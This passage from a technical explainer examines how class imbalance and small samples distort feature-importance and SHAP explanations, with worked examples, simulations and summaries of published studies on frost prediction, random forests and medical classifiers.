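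According to the paper, each model also had its own split into training and test data, so the explained examples changed along with the model. In the breast cancer data, using the same test set for every model reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435. The figures for imbalanced classes may therefore overstate how much the models themselves differed.

### Changing a frost forecast slightly

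Another way to measure stability, as in the SMOTE comparison described earlier, is to change the explained examples slightly instead of retraining the model. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues, 2025) does this for a neural network that predicts frost in Polish municipalities from eight weather variables. Only 1% of the examples were frost events, identified from insurance records, but the dataset was large enough to include about 2,500 for training and 300 for testing.

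Random noise can produce combinations of weather that never occur, so Vascotto and colleagues also used real data to guide the changes:

1. They grouped the validation data into clusters of about ten similar examples and chose a typical example from each.
2. For each test example, they found its cluster and randomly picked a typical example from one of the five nearest other clusters.
3. They moved each variable of the test example about 5% of the way towards that typical example.
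4. They repeated this to create 100 altered copies, discarding any for which the network predicted a different class.

They then calculated robustness and consistency scores. Robustness is the average rank correlation between the explanation of the original example and those of its altered copies. Consistency is the rank correlation between the original explanation and a weighted average of the copies' explanations, with closer copies counting more. The table shows both scores for frost events. Three of the methods explain neural networks by passing information backwards from the output to the inputs, and the fourth, the ensemble, combines them.

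| Method | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepLIFT | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble | 79.0% | 89.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 76.8% | 89.9% |

With eight features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 97.6%, about DeepLIFT's average. Swapping all four neighbouring pairs gives 90.5%, and the Integrated Gradients rankings typically changed slightly more than such a swap would change them. The higher consistency scores are partly due to averaging, which cancels some of the differences between the copies.

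Although these explanations were fairly stable, the network's F1 score on the test data was only 0.51 for frost events, compared with 1.00 for non-events, so it missed many frosts or raised many false alarms.

Vascotto and colleagues also found that random noise reduced the robustness of explanations more for frost events than for non-events, with every method they tried. In the lung cancer study, imbalance in the training data affected the explanations of both classes about equally. The two results are compatible because Vascotto and colleagues changed the examples being explained, not the training data.

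Vascotto and colleagues argue that random noise moves frost events further from realistic weather than it moves non-events. If so, part of the apparent fragility of rare-class explanations comes from the test itself. Moving each example towards a typical one instead reduces this problem but may not remove it, because 99% of the validation data are non-events and the typical example used for a frost event will often be a day without frost. Discarding altered copies that the network no longer classifies as frost may also make frost explanations look more stable than they are, because it removes some of the copies whose explanations would probably have changed most.

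## Random forests that hardly ever predict the rare class

The loan and frost studies explained a model's numerical output. Permutation importance instead measures how much a model's performance drops when a feature is shuffled, so it also depends on how the analyst measures performance. Analysts often use accuracy, the share of examples that the model labels correctly. If a model almost never predicts the rare class, shuffling even a useful feature may change hardly any of its predictions.

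### How a random forest computes permutation importance

In a random forest, the training examples left out of a tree's random sample, known as out-of-bag examples, serve as that tree's own test data. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, describe the standard calculation for one feature:

1. Each tree classifies its out-of-bag examples, which gives its error rate.
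2. The software shuffles the feature's values among these examples, and the tree classifies them again.
3. The increase in the error rate, averaged over all the trees, is the feature's importance.

A per-class score uses only the out-of-bag examples of one class. If the class mix is the same for every tree, the overall score is a weighted average:

overall importance = prevalence × rare-class importance + (1 − prevalence) × common-class importance

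At 5% prevalence, the common class has 19 times the weight of the rare class, the same dilution as in the simulated SHAP scores.

Analysts can also shuffle features in a separate test set and measure the whole forest's performance. The two constructed cases below use this method with 950 common-class and 50 rare-class examples.

### A model that always predicts the common class

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 examples have a warning sign, and 40 of those 100 belong to the rare class. The model gives each of the 100 a 0.40 probability of being rare. It gives each of the other 900, 10 of which are rare, a probability of 0.011. These predictions are calibrated, but they are all below the usual decision threshold of 0.5, so the model labels every example as common.

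Shuffling the warning sign moves some probabilities from 0.40 to 0.011 and others in the opposite direction. None crosses 0.5, so no label changes. The table compares four performance measures, and the values after shuffling are averages over many shuffles. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct labels in each class, averaged over the two classes. AUC counts a tie in predicted probability between a rare-class and a common-class example as half a correct ordering.

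| Performance measure | Before shuffling | After shuffling | Importance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.05 | 0.930 | 0.860 | 0.070 |
| AUC | 0.868 | 0.500 | 0.368 |

The zeros correctly describe the model's decisions at a threshold of 0.5, since the warning sign never changes the predicted label. They do not mean that the model learned nothing from the sign, because the predicted risk is 36 times as high with it as without it.

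Balanced accuracy does not help here because it still depends only on the predicted labels. It is a reasonable choice when the model predicts both classes often enough. *Feature-based analysis of oral narratives from Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) uses it to score features in a model that identifies children who need intervention, averaging the results of 100 shuffles per feature.

Lowering the threshold helps. *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (Demaria, 2025) describes a random forest classifier that predicts the rare class whenever its probability is at least its prevalence in the training data. At a threshold of 0.05, the model in the example finds 40 of the 50 rare cases, and the warning sign gets a positive score. But accuracy is lower than at 0.5, so an analyst who chose the threshold by accuracy would not pick 0.05.

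The standard tree-by-tree calculation may give the warning sign a small positive score even at the usual threshold, because individual trees can predict the rare class for some examples though the forest as a whole never does.

### When the two classes change in opposite directions

The second model predicts the rare class for 20 examples, half of them correctly. After the analyst shuffles one feature, the model predicts the rare class for only seven.

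| | Correct before | Correct after | Importance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare class (50 examples) | 10 | 2 | +0.160 |
| Common class (950 examples) | 940 | 945 | −0.005 |
| All examples | 950 | 947 | +0.003 |

The model loses most of its ability to find rare cases, but overall it classifies only three fewer examples in 1,000 correctly. Shuffling a noise feature could change that many predictions by chance, so ranking features by overall accuracy may not separate this one from noise. Balanced accuracy falls by 0.077, which is much easier to distinguish from noise.

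The feature's score for the common class is negative because, without the feature, the model predicts the rare class less often and raises five false alarms instead of ten. This does not mean that the feature is misleading, since a model that never predicted the rare class would have perfect accuracy on the common class.

Shuffling tends to push predictions towards the common class because 95% of the shuffled values come from common-class examples, so an example of either class usually receives a value typical of the common class. Janitza and colleagues add that a tree trained on very imbalanced data predicts the rare class only for a specific pattern of values, which shuffling easily destroys but rarely creates.

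They confirmed this in simulated data with 500 examples, 5% of them from the rare class. When they shuffled informative features, error rates rose much more for the rare class than for the common class, and the overall scores closely resembled those for the common class.

### Replacing the error rate with AUC

Janitza and colleagues proposed measuring each tree's performance by its AUC:

AUC-based importance = average over trees of (AUC before shuffling − AUC after shuffling)

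A tree sorts each example into a final group, or leaf. The example's predicted rare-class probability is the share of training examples in that leaf that belong to the rare class. The calculation leaves out trees whose out-of-bag examples all belong to one class, because AUC requires examples from both classes.

To test the measure, they simulated datasets with 65 features. Fifty were noise, and the other 15 were informative, with averages that differed between the classes by 1 standard deviation for five features, 0.75 for another five and 0.5 for the last five. The datasets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and a prevalence between 50% and 1%. For each combination of size and prevalence, they simulated 100 datasets and trained a forest of 1,000 trees on each. They left out 100 examples at 1% because such a dataset would have only one rare-class example.

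They judged each importance measure by the probability that a random informative feature scored higher than a random noise feature. Both measures performed about equally well on balanced data and got worse as one class became rarer, but the error-based measure deteriorated faster. With 500 examples and a prevalence of 1%, which leaves only five rare-class examples, the error-based measure was no better than chance, while the AUC-based measure still carried some information.

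Dataset size also mattered. A prevalence of 10% hardly affected either measure with 1,000 examples, 100 of them from the rare class, but it clearly harmed both with 100 examples, ten of them from the rare class. As in the lung cancer and loan studies, the decline may therefore come from the small number of rare-class examples as well as the low prevalence, which Janitza and colleagues acknowledge. This does not undermine the comparison between the measures, since both were tested on the same datasets.

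For the real-data test, Janitza and colleagues used 2,613 sites in plant RNA. The plant's cells edit about half of these sites after copying them from DNA. Most of the 43 features described neighbouring letters in the genetic sequence. The researchers added a shuffled copy of each feature as noise, then discarded edited sites to create imbalance. Both measures separated the real features from the copies perfectly until edited sites made up less than 40% of the data. At 30%, the AUC-based measure was clearly better, and its advantage was largest between 15% and 5%.

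The new measure probably did better mainly because it gave both classes equal weight. Ranking may have contributed less than the measure's name suggests. In the simulation, Janitza and colleagues grew the trees to maximum depth, so most leaves should contain training examples of only one class and give probabilities of 0 or 1. When a model's output can take only two values, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, as it does for the warning-sign model at a threshold of 0.05.

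Equal weighting does not change the trees. If the training data are so imbalanced that the trees hardly use an informative feature, shuffling that feature will barely change the AUC. Janitza and colleagues consider the error-based measure useful for estimating how much the error rate would rise without a feature, but they recommend the AUC-based version for ranking features by how well they distinguish the classes.

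### When only a few rare-class examples are available

Each rare-class example scores higher than some share of the common-class examples, and the AUC is the average of these shares. With five rare-class examples, a single one can change the AUC by up to 0.2. Adding common-class examples does little to reduce this uncertainty.

Nam and Han (2023), in *Random Forest Variable Importance-based Selection Algorithm in Class Imbalance Problem*, repeated the simulation with smaller datasets and 30 features, 15 of them informative. They ranked the features and counted how many informative ones ranked outside their correct group (strong, moderate or weak). The table shows the totals when there were 20 common-class examples for each rare one.

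| Importance measure | 50 examples (about 2 rare) | 100 examples (about 5 rare) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permutation, accuracy | 8 | 1 |
| Permutation, AUC | 6 | 0 |
| Permutation, AUC, with undersampling | 4 | 3 |
| Permutation, AUC, with oversampling | 0 | 0 |
| Built-in importance | 1 | 0 |

With two rare-class examples, the AUC-based measure is only slightly better than the accuracy-based one. Nam and Han attribute this to the shortage of rare-class examples in the out-of-bag data. If each tree's training sample includes a given example with a probability of about 0.63, it includes both rare examples 40% of the time, which leaves none for testing. It includes neither 14% of the time, and the tree then learns nothing about the rare class. Fewer than half of the trees can therefore contribute to the score.

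Oversampling appears to solve the problem, but this result may be unreliable because Nam and Han duplicated the rare-class examples before training the forest. Copies of the same example could therefore end up in both a tree's training sample and its out-of-bag data. With two examples copied about 24 times each, almost every tree is tested on examples it has already seen. A noise feature that happens to separate these two examples from the rest could then get a high score.

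Such accidents would hardly show in the table, because Nam and Han based the ranking on 100 simulated datasets combined. A different noise feature benefits by chance in each dataset, so the errors largely cancel. An analyst has only one dataset, so they can't rely on this cancellation. The same caution applies to the built-in importance, which also comes from the training data, and to the result that no measure misplaced any feature when there were 250 or more examples.

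Small AUC-based scores can be noisy in ordinary applications too. *Moral Distress, Moral Resilience, and Organizational Factors in Predicting Consideration of Leaving* reports permutation importance for a random forest trained on survey data from nurses, across 25 rounds of training and testing. Shuffling the most important feature lowered the AUC by an average of 0.037, with a standard deviation of 0.019, and the score was positive in 24 rounds. Five other features had an average score of only 0.002, with standard deviations between 0.005 and 0.009, so their order means little.

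### Alternatives to AUC

AUC can also hide errors that matter in practice. Suppose a rare-class example has the highest predicted risk of all, and shuffling a feature moves 19 of the 950 common-class examples above it. The share of common-class examples ranked below it falls only from 1 to 0.98, but a doctor working down the list would now see 19 false alarms before reaching this patient.

In *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) advise against using AUC as the main performance measure when imbalance is extreme. They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted with true labels, and F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding rare cases. Both depend on the decision threshold, so using them for permutation importance would bring back the original problem. At a threshold of 0.5, neither would change when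 the analyst shuffled a feature in the warning-sign model.

They also recommend the area under the precision-recall curve as a supplement. Precision is the share of rare-class predictions that are correct, and the curve shows how it changes as a lower threshold finds more of the rare cases. The area needs no fixed threshold and responds strongly to false alarms among the highest-scored cases. *Repeated Internal Validation and Interpretation of Models Predicting Surgery* uses it to rank features in a random forest that predicts surgery after knee injuries, and also reports AUC-based scores. Ranking cases at random gives an area roughly equal to the rare class's share of the data, so importance scores based on this measure are hard to compare between datasets with different class mixes.

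### Comparisons with other importance measures

In a diploma thesis at TU Wien, Glamocak compared AUC-based permutation importance with SHAP and the models' built-in importance on 17 datasets, with prevalences from 1.2% to 44.4%. Glamocak selected features with each measure, then trained new models on those features to test how useful the selection was. The table gives the average AUC for random forests trained on undersampled data.

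| Importance measure | Features holding 50% of total importance | Features holding 80% | Top half of features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SHAP | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.884 |
| Built-in | 0.841 | 0.886 | 0.881 |
| Permutation, AUC | 0.770 | 0.805 | 0.874 |

Permutation importance did much worse than the other two measures in the first two columns but almost as well in the third. It concentrated the total score on a few features, so the 50% and 80% cut-offs selected very small sets. Its coefficient of variation across features was about three times that of the other measures. The poor results are therefore mostly due to the cut-off rule, and permutation importance may have ranked the features nearly as well as the others did.

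Glamocak calculated the scores on the training data, which may explain part of this concentration. A forest often ranks its own training examples almost perfectly, and shuffling one of several related features may leave that ranking intact. Glamocak also tuned the models' settings on the test data, so the AUCs are probably somewhat too high. No combination of model, balancing method and importance measure was clearly best in statistical tests. The thesis does not include accuracy-based permutation importance, so it cannot show how much the AUC-based version improves on it.

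Demaria recommends using minimal depth instead of performance measures. Minimal depth records how close to the top of a tree a feature first appears. It does not depend on a decision threshold, but it describes how the trees were built rather than how much their predictions rely on a feature. Demaria's tests on real data, with prevalences of about 12% to 43%, compare two cut-offs for minimal depth but do not compare minimal depth with permutation importance. These tests therefore do not directly support the argument that minimal depth works better under severe imbalance.

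## A test set with six examples of one class

In the previous cases, class imbalance affected the model, the reference data or the measure of performance. Even when all of these are sound, per-class scores can mislead if one class has too few explained examples. An invented example isolates this problem.

A company trains a classifier to sort customer messages into five classes. The test set has 1,000 messages: 600 about billing, 250 about delivery, 100 about account access, 44 about rude staff and 6 about dangerous products. The features are 50 words, each present or absent. An analyst calculates SHAP values for the probability of each message's true class. A word's per-class score is the mean of its SHAP values over the messages in that class, and a bar chart shows the absolute value of each mean.

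### How the smallest class comes to dominate

Suppose a word's SHAP values vary between the messages of a class with a standard deviation of σ. If the n messages are independent, the standard error of the mean is:

standard error = σ/√n

The standard error is therefore ten times as large for six messages as for 600.

Now suppose the word's true mean in a class is zero, because it raises the probability for some messages and lowers it for others. The estimated mean will miss zero by some amount, and taking the absolute value turns every miss into a positive bar. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected length of the bar is:

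expected absolute value of the mean = σ√(2/(πn))

Here π is the circle constant, not the prevalence. The table uses σ = 0.1 for every word and class. The last column gives the average length of the longest bar among 50 independent words whose true means are all zero.

| Messages in the class | Standard error | Expected bar for one word | Longest of 50 bars |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
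| 250 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 44 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The whole chart has 250 bars. If every true mean were zero, the ten longest bars would usually all belong to the class with six messages. An analyst might conclude that the model relies on a few strong cues for dangerous products and on weak ones for everything else.

The bias affects only words that the model uses. A word that the model does not use has a SHAP value of exactly zero for every message, so its bar is zero in every class.

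Plotting signed means removes the bias but not the noise, and the smallest class then fills both ends of the ranking. Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* (2007) describes the same pattern in other data. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, but so are the counties with the highest rates. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, the smallest 3% accounted for six of the 50 schools with the highest reading scores and nine of the 50 with the lowest. If school size made no difference, we would expect one or two in each group.

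The mean of absolute values does not have this bias, because the analyst removes the signs before averaging. For a word with normally distributed scores around zero and σ = 0.1, the expected mean absolute value is 0.080 whether the class has six messages or 600. But its standard error is 0.025 for six messages and 0.0025 for 600. The longest of 50 such bars would average about 0.14 in the smallest class and 0.085 in the largest, so an analyst who looks only at the longest bars will still overrate the rare class.

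### How the same class comes to score zero

Small classes can also hide real effects. Suppose the word "burnt" occurs in 5% of all messages about dangerous products. It has a SHAP value of 0.30 when it occurs and zero when it does not, so its true mean is 0.015. The test set contains only six of these messages, which leads to the following estimates:

| Messages containing "burnt" | Probability | Estimated mean |
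|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 6 | 74% | 0 |
| 1 of 6 | 23% | 0.05 |
| 2 or more of 6 | 3% | 0.10 or more |

The estimate is either zero or more than three times too high. The chance of missing the word completely would fall to 10% with 44 messages and to 0.6% with 100.

An analyst can also work backwards from a zero. If a share q of the class shows some effect, the chance that none of n messages shows it is (1−q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on q:

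95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six messages the bound is 39%, so even if none of the six shows the effect, more than a third of all messages about dangerous products might show it. The bound falls to 6.6% for 44 messages and 0.5% for 600.

A word that appears in none of the six messages may still have a score, because SHAP treats its absence as an input value. *Automated Tariff Classification of Organic Chemicals Using Molecular Fingerprints* gives an example from a model that assigns chemicals to customs categories. In category 2912, no chemical contained a halogen such as chlorine, but the halogen feature had the second-highest signed mean SHAP value, 0.573. For the messages, such a score would describe only the effect of the word's absence. The customs study lists the share of examples with each feature beside its score, so readers can spot these cases.

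### Empty groups

Some analysts average attribution scores only over the messages that the model classifies correctly, or only over those it assigns to the class. Either choice can leave very few messages or none. If the model correctly classifies a third of all messages about dangerous products, the chance that it misclassifies all six in the test set is (2/3)^6, or 9%.

The mean of an empty group is undefined. Many programs return a missing value, but some code starts with a table of zeros and fills in only the groups that contain examples, or replaces missing values with zeros before plotting. The chart then shows a score of zero for all 50 words. A row of exact zeros suggests an empty group, because sampling error would not normally produce one for words the model uses. Printing the number of explained examples beside each class makes an empty group obvious.

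Averages over non-empty groups can also be misleading. Suppose the model gives the six messages probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for their true class, with a base value of 0.01, and classifies the first three correctly. By the sum rule, the sum of a message's SHAP values averages 0.69 across those three messages but 0.40 across all six. Averaging only over correct predictions halves the sample and selects the messages with the highest totals.

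### Bootstrap intervals

Analysts often use the bootstrap to measure sampling error. For the rare class, the procedure is:

1. Draw six messages at random from the six available, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the mean score of the word over this resample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

The resamples contain only the six original messages. If none of them includes "burnt", every resample has a mean of zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a similar failure in standard intervals for a language model's accuracy, which shrink to zero width when the model gets every question right or every one wrong.

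If one or two of the six messages contain "burnt", the bootstrap interval includes the true mean of 0.015. This happens in only about 26% of samples, so an interval that should include the true mean in 95% of samples misses it in almost three-quarters of them.

Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for words that occur in every message. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives two reasons. The bootstrap underestimates the standard error by a factor of √((n−1)/n), which is 0.91 for six examples. It also does not account for the uncertainty in σ, which the analyst estimates from the same six examples. The usual t interval accounts for it by multiplying the standard error by 2.57 instead of 1.96. Together, the two errors make the bootstrap interval about 30% too narrow.

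Hesterberg calculates that such an interval misses the true value on each side 7.7% of the time with five examples and 4.8% with ten, compared with a target of 2.5%. The same calculation for six gives 6.7%, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 87% of the time. This assumes normally distributed data, and skewed scores can make coverage much worse. Drawing more resamples makes the interval more repeatable but adds no information about the class.

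Simulations of classifier accuracy support these warnings. Bowyer and colleagues generated 80,000 sets of test results with between 3 and 100 questions each. Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the normal distribution both contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained it only 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for text classifiers tested on 10 to 250 examples.

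Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for proportions, such as the share of rare-class messages that the model recognises. If it recognises three of six, the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 81%. Anglin also proposes adding one or two artificial successes and the same number of failures before bootstrapping, which prevents the interval from collapsing. Adding artificial messages is harder for SHAP values, because the analyst would have to invent a score for each one.

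For a word that occurs in few messages, one option is to estimate its frequency and its effect separately. The Wilson interval for zero occurrences in six messages runs from 0% to 39%. If messages in other classes suggest that "burnt" scores about 0.30 when present, its mean in the rare class could be from 0 to 0.12. This range is wide and depends on the word having a similar effect across classes, but it contains the true mean of 0.015.

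Resampling the entire test set creates another problem, because the number of rare-class messages varies from one resample to the next. About one resample in 400 would contain none. Anglin excludes resamples without a positive case in her simulations. If the software scores them as zero instead, they pull the interval towards zero.

Specialised methods are only beginning to appear. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that analysts widely use the mean absolute SHAP value but had no way to calculate its confidence interval, and proposes one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops intervals for a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. Both methods rely on approximations that improve as the sample grows, so neither guarantees a reliable interval for six examples.

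All these intervals measure the uncertainty from sampling the explained examples. If they are computed with the model held fixed, they leave out the variation between retrained models, which the loan study measured.

### Near-duplicate messages

The calculations so far treat the six messages as independent. But two customers may have sent three versions of the same complaint each. The effective number of messages is then:

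effective number = n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

Here m is the number of messages in each group of near-duplicates, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to test prompts written from shared templates. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.8, six messages carry about as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.041 to 0.066.

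If the copies are identical, each group counts as a single observation, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The six messages then count as only two observations. The chance of missing "burnt" rises from 74% to 90%, and the upper bound for an effect that appears in none of the messages rises from 39% to 78%.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for these correlations. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were also unreliable in small samples. Anglin shows that the analyst must adjust both the effective number of texts and the multiplier in the t interval. With two independent customers, the multiplier is 12.7, so for σ = 0.1 the interval extends 0.90 on either side of the mean. This is too wide to be useful for a score based on probabilities.

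Duplicates can also be much more common in some classes than in others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a widely used collection of scanned documents in 16 categories. About 35% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, but the share was 82% for specifications and only 2% for file folders. The score for specifications therefore mostly measures performance on documents that the model has, in effect, already seen. A new random split would not help, because duplicates would again end up in both the training and test sets.

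*Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (2021) found duplicate documents, some with different labels, in several standard text datasets. One dataset originally allowed several labels per document, and an earlier study had stored a separate copy for each label. The same text can then count toward the averages of two classes.

### Partial pooling across classes

An analyst can reduce the noise by borrowing information from the larger classes. Partial pooling moves each class's mean towards the average of all the classes, and moves it further when the class has fewer examples:

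pooled score = w × class mean + (1−w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true means across classes. Wainer describes the underlying principle, Kelley's equation, in which the best estimate lies between the observed value and the average of its group.

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.03, the weight w on the class's own mean is 98% for a class with 600 messages, 80% for one with 44 and 35% for one with six. If a word has an overall mean of 0.01 and an estimated mean of 0.10 in the rare class, its pooled score there is 0.04. If the true means vary as assumed, pooling reduces the typical error for the rare class from 0.041 to 0.024.

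Researchers use the same idea to compare models on tests of unequal size. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to reduce fluctuations in scores on a task with few questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that it gives more stable estimates than treating groups as identical or as unrelated, particularly when the groups differ in size.

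However, pooling also shrinks real differences. If the word's true mean in the rare class is 0.10, the pooled score still averages only 0.04, and the typical error is 0.060, compared with 0.041 without pooling. This is a serious drawback for per-class scores, where words such as "burnt" are useful because they matter for one class and not for the others.

The analyst also has to estimate τ, and five classes provide little information about it. Using all 50 words together gives a more precise estimate, but it assumes that general and specialised words vary equally between classes. Pooling the rare class with one or two related classes may be more reasonable than pooling it with all four, but this is another choice the analyst needs to report.

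### Collecting more examples

Pooling provides no new evidence about the rare class. The analyst needs 59 messages from that class to have a 95% chance of seeing a word that occurs in 5% of the class's messages, and about 385 to estimate a mean score to within 0.01 when σ = 0.1.

If 0.6% of messages are about dangerous products, a random test set would need almost 10,000 messages to include 59 of them. Collecting extra messages from the rare class alone takes less work and works just as well for averages within that class, as long as the selection doesn't depend on the features. Searching for "burnt", for example, would find relevant messages but make the word look far more common in that class than it is.

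*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces a tool that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 examples and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100. Arawjo based the minimum of 15 only loosely on simulations, so it is a rule of thumb. The tool would give no interval for the class with six messages.

### Class counts in two medical studies

Real studies have classes this small. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five types of model on blood tests from 615 people, most of them healthy blood donors. Alalawi explained the predictions for a fixed subset of 50 people from the test set. The last two columns of the table show what a random draw of 50 would contain.

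| Class | All people | Test set | Expected among the 50 | Chance of none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Donors | 540 | 108 | 43.9 | 0% |
| Hepatitis | 24 | 5 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Fibrosis | 21 | 4 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Cirrhosis | 30 | 6 | 2.4 | 4% |

Before training, Alalawi merged seven suspect blood donors with the other donors because a class of seven would be too small for reliable estimates. Merging is an extreme form of pooling, since the smaller class no longer has its own scores.

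Alalawi calculated the cirrhosis scores by averaging the SHAP values for the cirrhosis output over all 50 people. In a random subset, about 44 of them would be donors and two or three would have cirrhosis. The donors would have most of the weight in the average, as the common class did in the simulated data, but the cirrhosis patients could still have a large influence. If a blood marker scored 2.0 for each of them and 0.2 for everyone else, they would contribute about a third of the average.

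An average over only the six cirrhosis patients in the test set would be more relevant, but imprecise. Its 95% t interval would extend about 1.05 standard deviations of the individual scores on either side of the mean, compared with 1.24 for the five hepatitis patients and 1.59 for the four fibrosis patients. An average over only correct predictions would be even less precise, because the models recognised only two or three of the hepatitis patients.

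The enzyme cholinesterase ranked first for cirrhosis in two of the tree-based models and second in the third. This is consistent with the liver producing less of it as cirrhosis advances. But agreement between the models does little to rule out sampling error. All three were trained on the same patients, and their rankings were calculated from the same 50 people, so one unusual patient could affect every ranking. The LIME results come from even fewer people, because Alalawi explained the prediction for only one representative patient per class.

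Alalawi acknowledges that a larger evaluation set would make the importance estimates more precise, and shows how unstable scores from a single split can be. Logistic regression had the best class-averaged F1 score on the test set, 0.790, but scored only 0.598 in five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn.

Cross-validation could improve the attribution scores too. Each of the 30 cirrhosis patients would have their prediction explained using a model that had not trained on them, and the t interval would shrink from ±1.05 to about ±0.37 standard deviations, although the average would mix explanations from five models. *Robustness of nutrient-based NOVA food classification under profile-separated nested validation* uses a similar approach for models that sort foods into four classes. It explains up to 25 held-out foods per class in each of five folds and reports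 how much the importance scores and rankings vary between folds.

A large dataset doesn't guarantee enough explained examples. Shah, ten Teije and Volders (2025), in *Can We Trust Explanation!*, used synthetic records of 60,000 breast cancer patients to predict treatments. For hormonal therapy, the classes were:

- no therapy: 26,977 patients
- before surgery: 664
- after surgery: 26,828
- before and after surgery: 1,433
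- without surgery: 4,098

A fifth of the data would contain about 133 patients who had hormonal therapy before surgery. With σ = 0.1, their mean score would have a standard error of about 0.009, which is precise enough for many purposes.

But Shah and colleagues tested the explanations on far fewer patients. They chose ten at random to measure how closely LIME and SHAP matched the model, and ten to measure whether repeated explanations agreed. A random ten from the original data would have an 89% chance of including no one who had hormonal therapy before surgery. They also used SMOTE to equalise the classes. If they drew the ten from the balanced data, each of the five classes would contribute two patients on average, many of them artificial. Their finding that SHAP was more stable than LIME may hold for the model as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any of the small classes.

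## Tests that separate an artefact from model behaviour

The message classifier can show how an analyst might investigate a suspicious score. Suppose its training set has 4,000 messages in the same proportions as the test set, so 24 are about dangerous products and 176 about rude staff. The company gives the five classes equal total weight in training, which keeps the predicted probabilities for small classes from being tiny. The bar chart then shows two odd results:

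- For dangerous products, with six test messages, the word "refund" has a bar of 0.07, more than twice as long as any other.
- For rude staff, with 44 test messages, no word has a bar longer than 0.01.

The analyst runs six tests, starting with the cheapest. All the figures for this example are invented, but they are consistent with each other.

### Counts, scale and background

The analyst first counts the explained messages in each class, the messages with missing scores and the distinct texts. The class for dangerous products has six messages and the other has 44, with no missing scores or duplicates. "Refund" occurs in three of those six messages and in 10% of all messages.

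Next, the analyst recalculates the scores in log-odds, because the probability scale can shrink them, as in the lung cancer models. The bar for "refund" is now 0.40, and the next longest in its class is 0.18. The longest bar for rude staff is 0.05, while the leading words for billing score between 0.20 and 0.30. Positive and negative scores are not cancelling out either, since the mean absolute score for rude staff is at most 0.11, compared with about 0.6 for the leading billing words.

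The score for "refund" is easy to check by hand. The model adds about 1.0 to the log-odds of dangerous products whenever the word occurs, whatever the other words are. The mean score is therefore this effect times the difference between two shares:

1.0 × (0.50 in the six messages − 0.10 in the background) = 0.40

When the background is an equal mix of the five classes, 11% of its messages contain "refund", and the word's score is 0.39. The longest bar for rude staff increases from 0.05 to 0.06.

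These checks rule out empty groups, missing values, the output scale and cancellation as explanations for the score. They also rule out dilution by other classes, since the analyst averaged only over each class's own messages. However, they rule out the choice of background only for the two backgrounds the analyst tried. The score would be 0.25 if the background were other messages about dangerous products, a quarter of which contain "refund".

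### Matched samples from the largest class

The analyst then asks how far a mean over six messages can stray by chance. The billing class has 600 test messages, so its means are fairly precise. The analyst draws six billing messages at random, calculates each word's mean billing score, and notes the largest gap from the 600-message means. The largest gap is 0.40 or more in 31% of 10,000 draws.

The gap from the full-class mean isolates the error from having only six messages. Counting how often the scores themselves reach 0.40 would be wrong, because some words really do indicate billing.

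To test whether sample size alone explains the flat scores for rude staff, the analyst repeatedly draws 44 billing messages. In each of the 10,000 draws, at least one of the 50 words scores above 0.05. Having only 44 messages would therefore not make a class look flat if its cues were as strong as those for billing.

By this test, chance could explain "refund" but not the flat row, unless the cues for rude staff are much weaker or rarer than those for billing. The test is ordinary subsampling and rests on the same arithmetic that gives the standard error of a mean. Janitza and colleagues used a related design when they discarded edited RNA sites, but they retrained the forest each time. Matched sampling does not retrain the model, so it cannot detect problems in training. It also assumes that scores vary about as much in the small class as in the large one. Repeating the draws with delivery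 messages would give some idea of how much this assumption matters.

### Retraining the model

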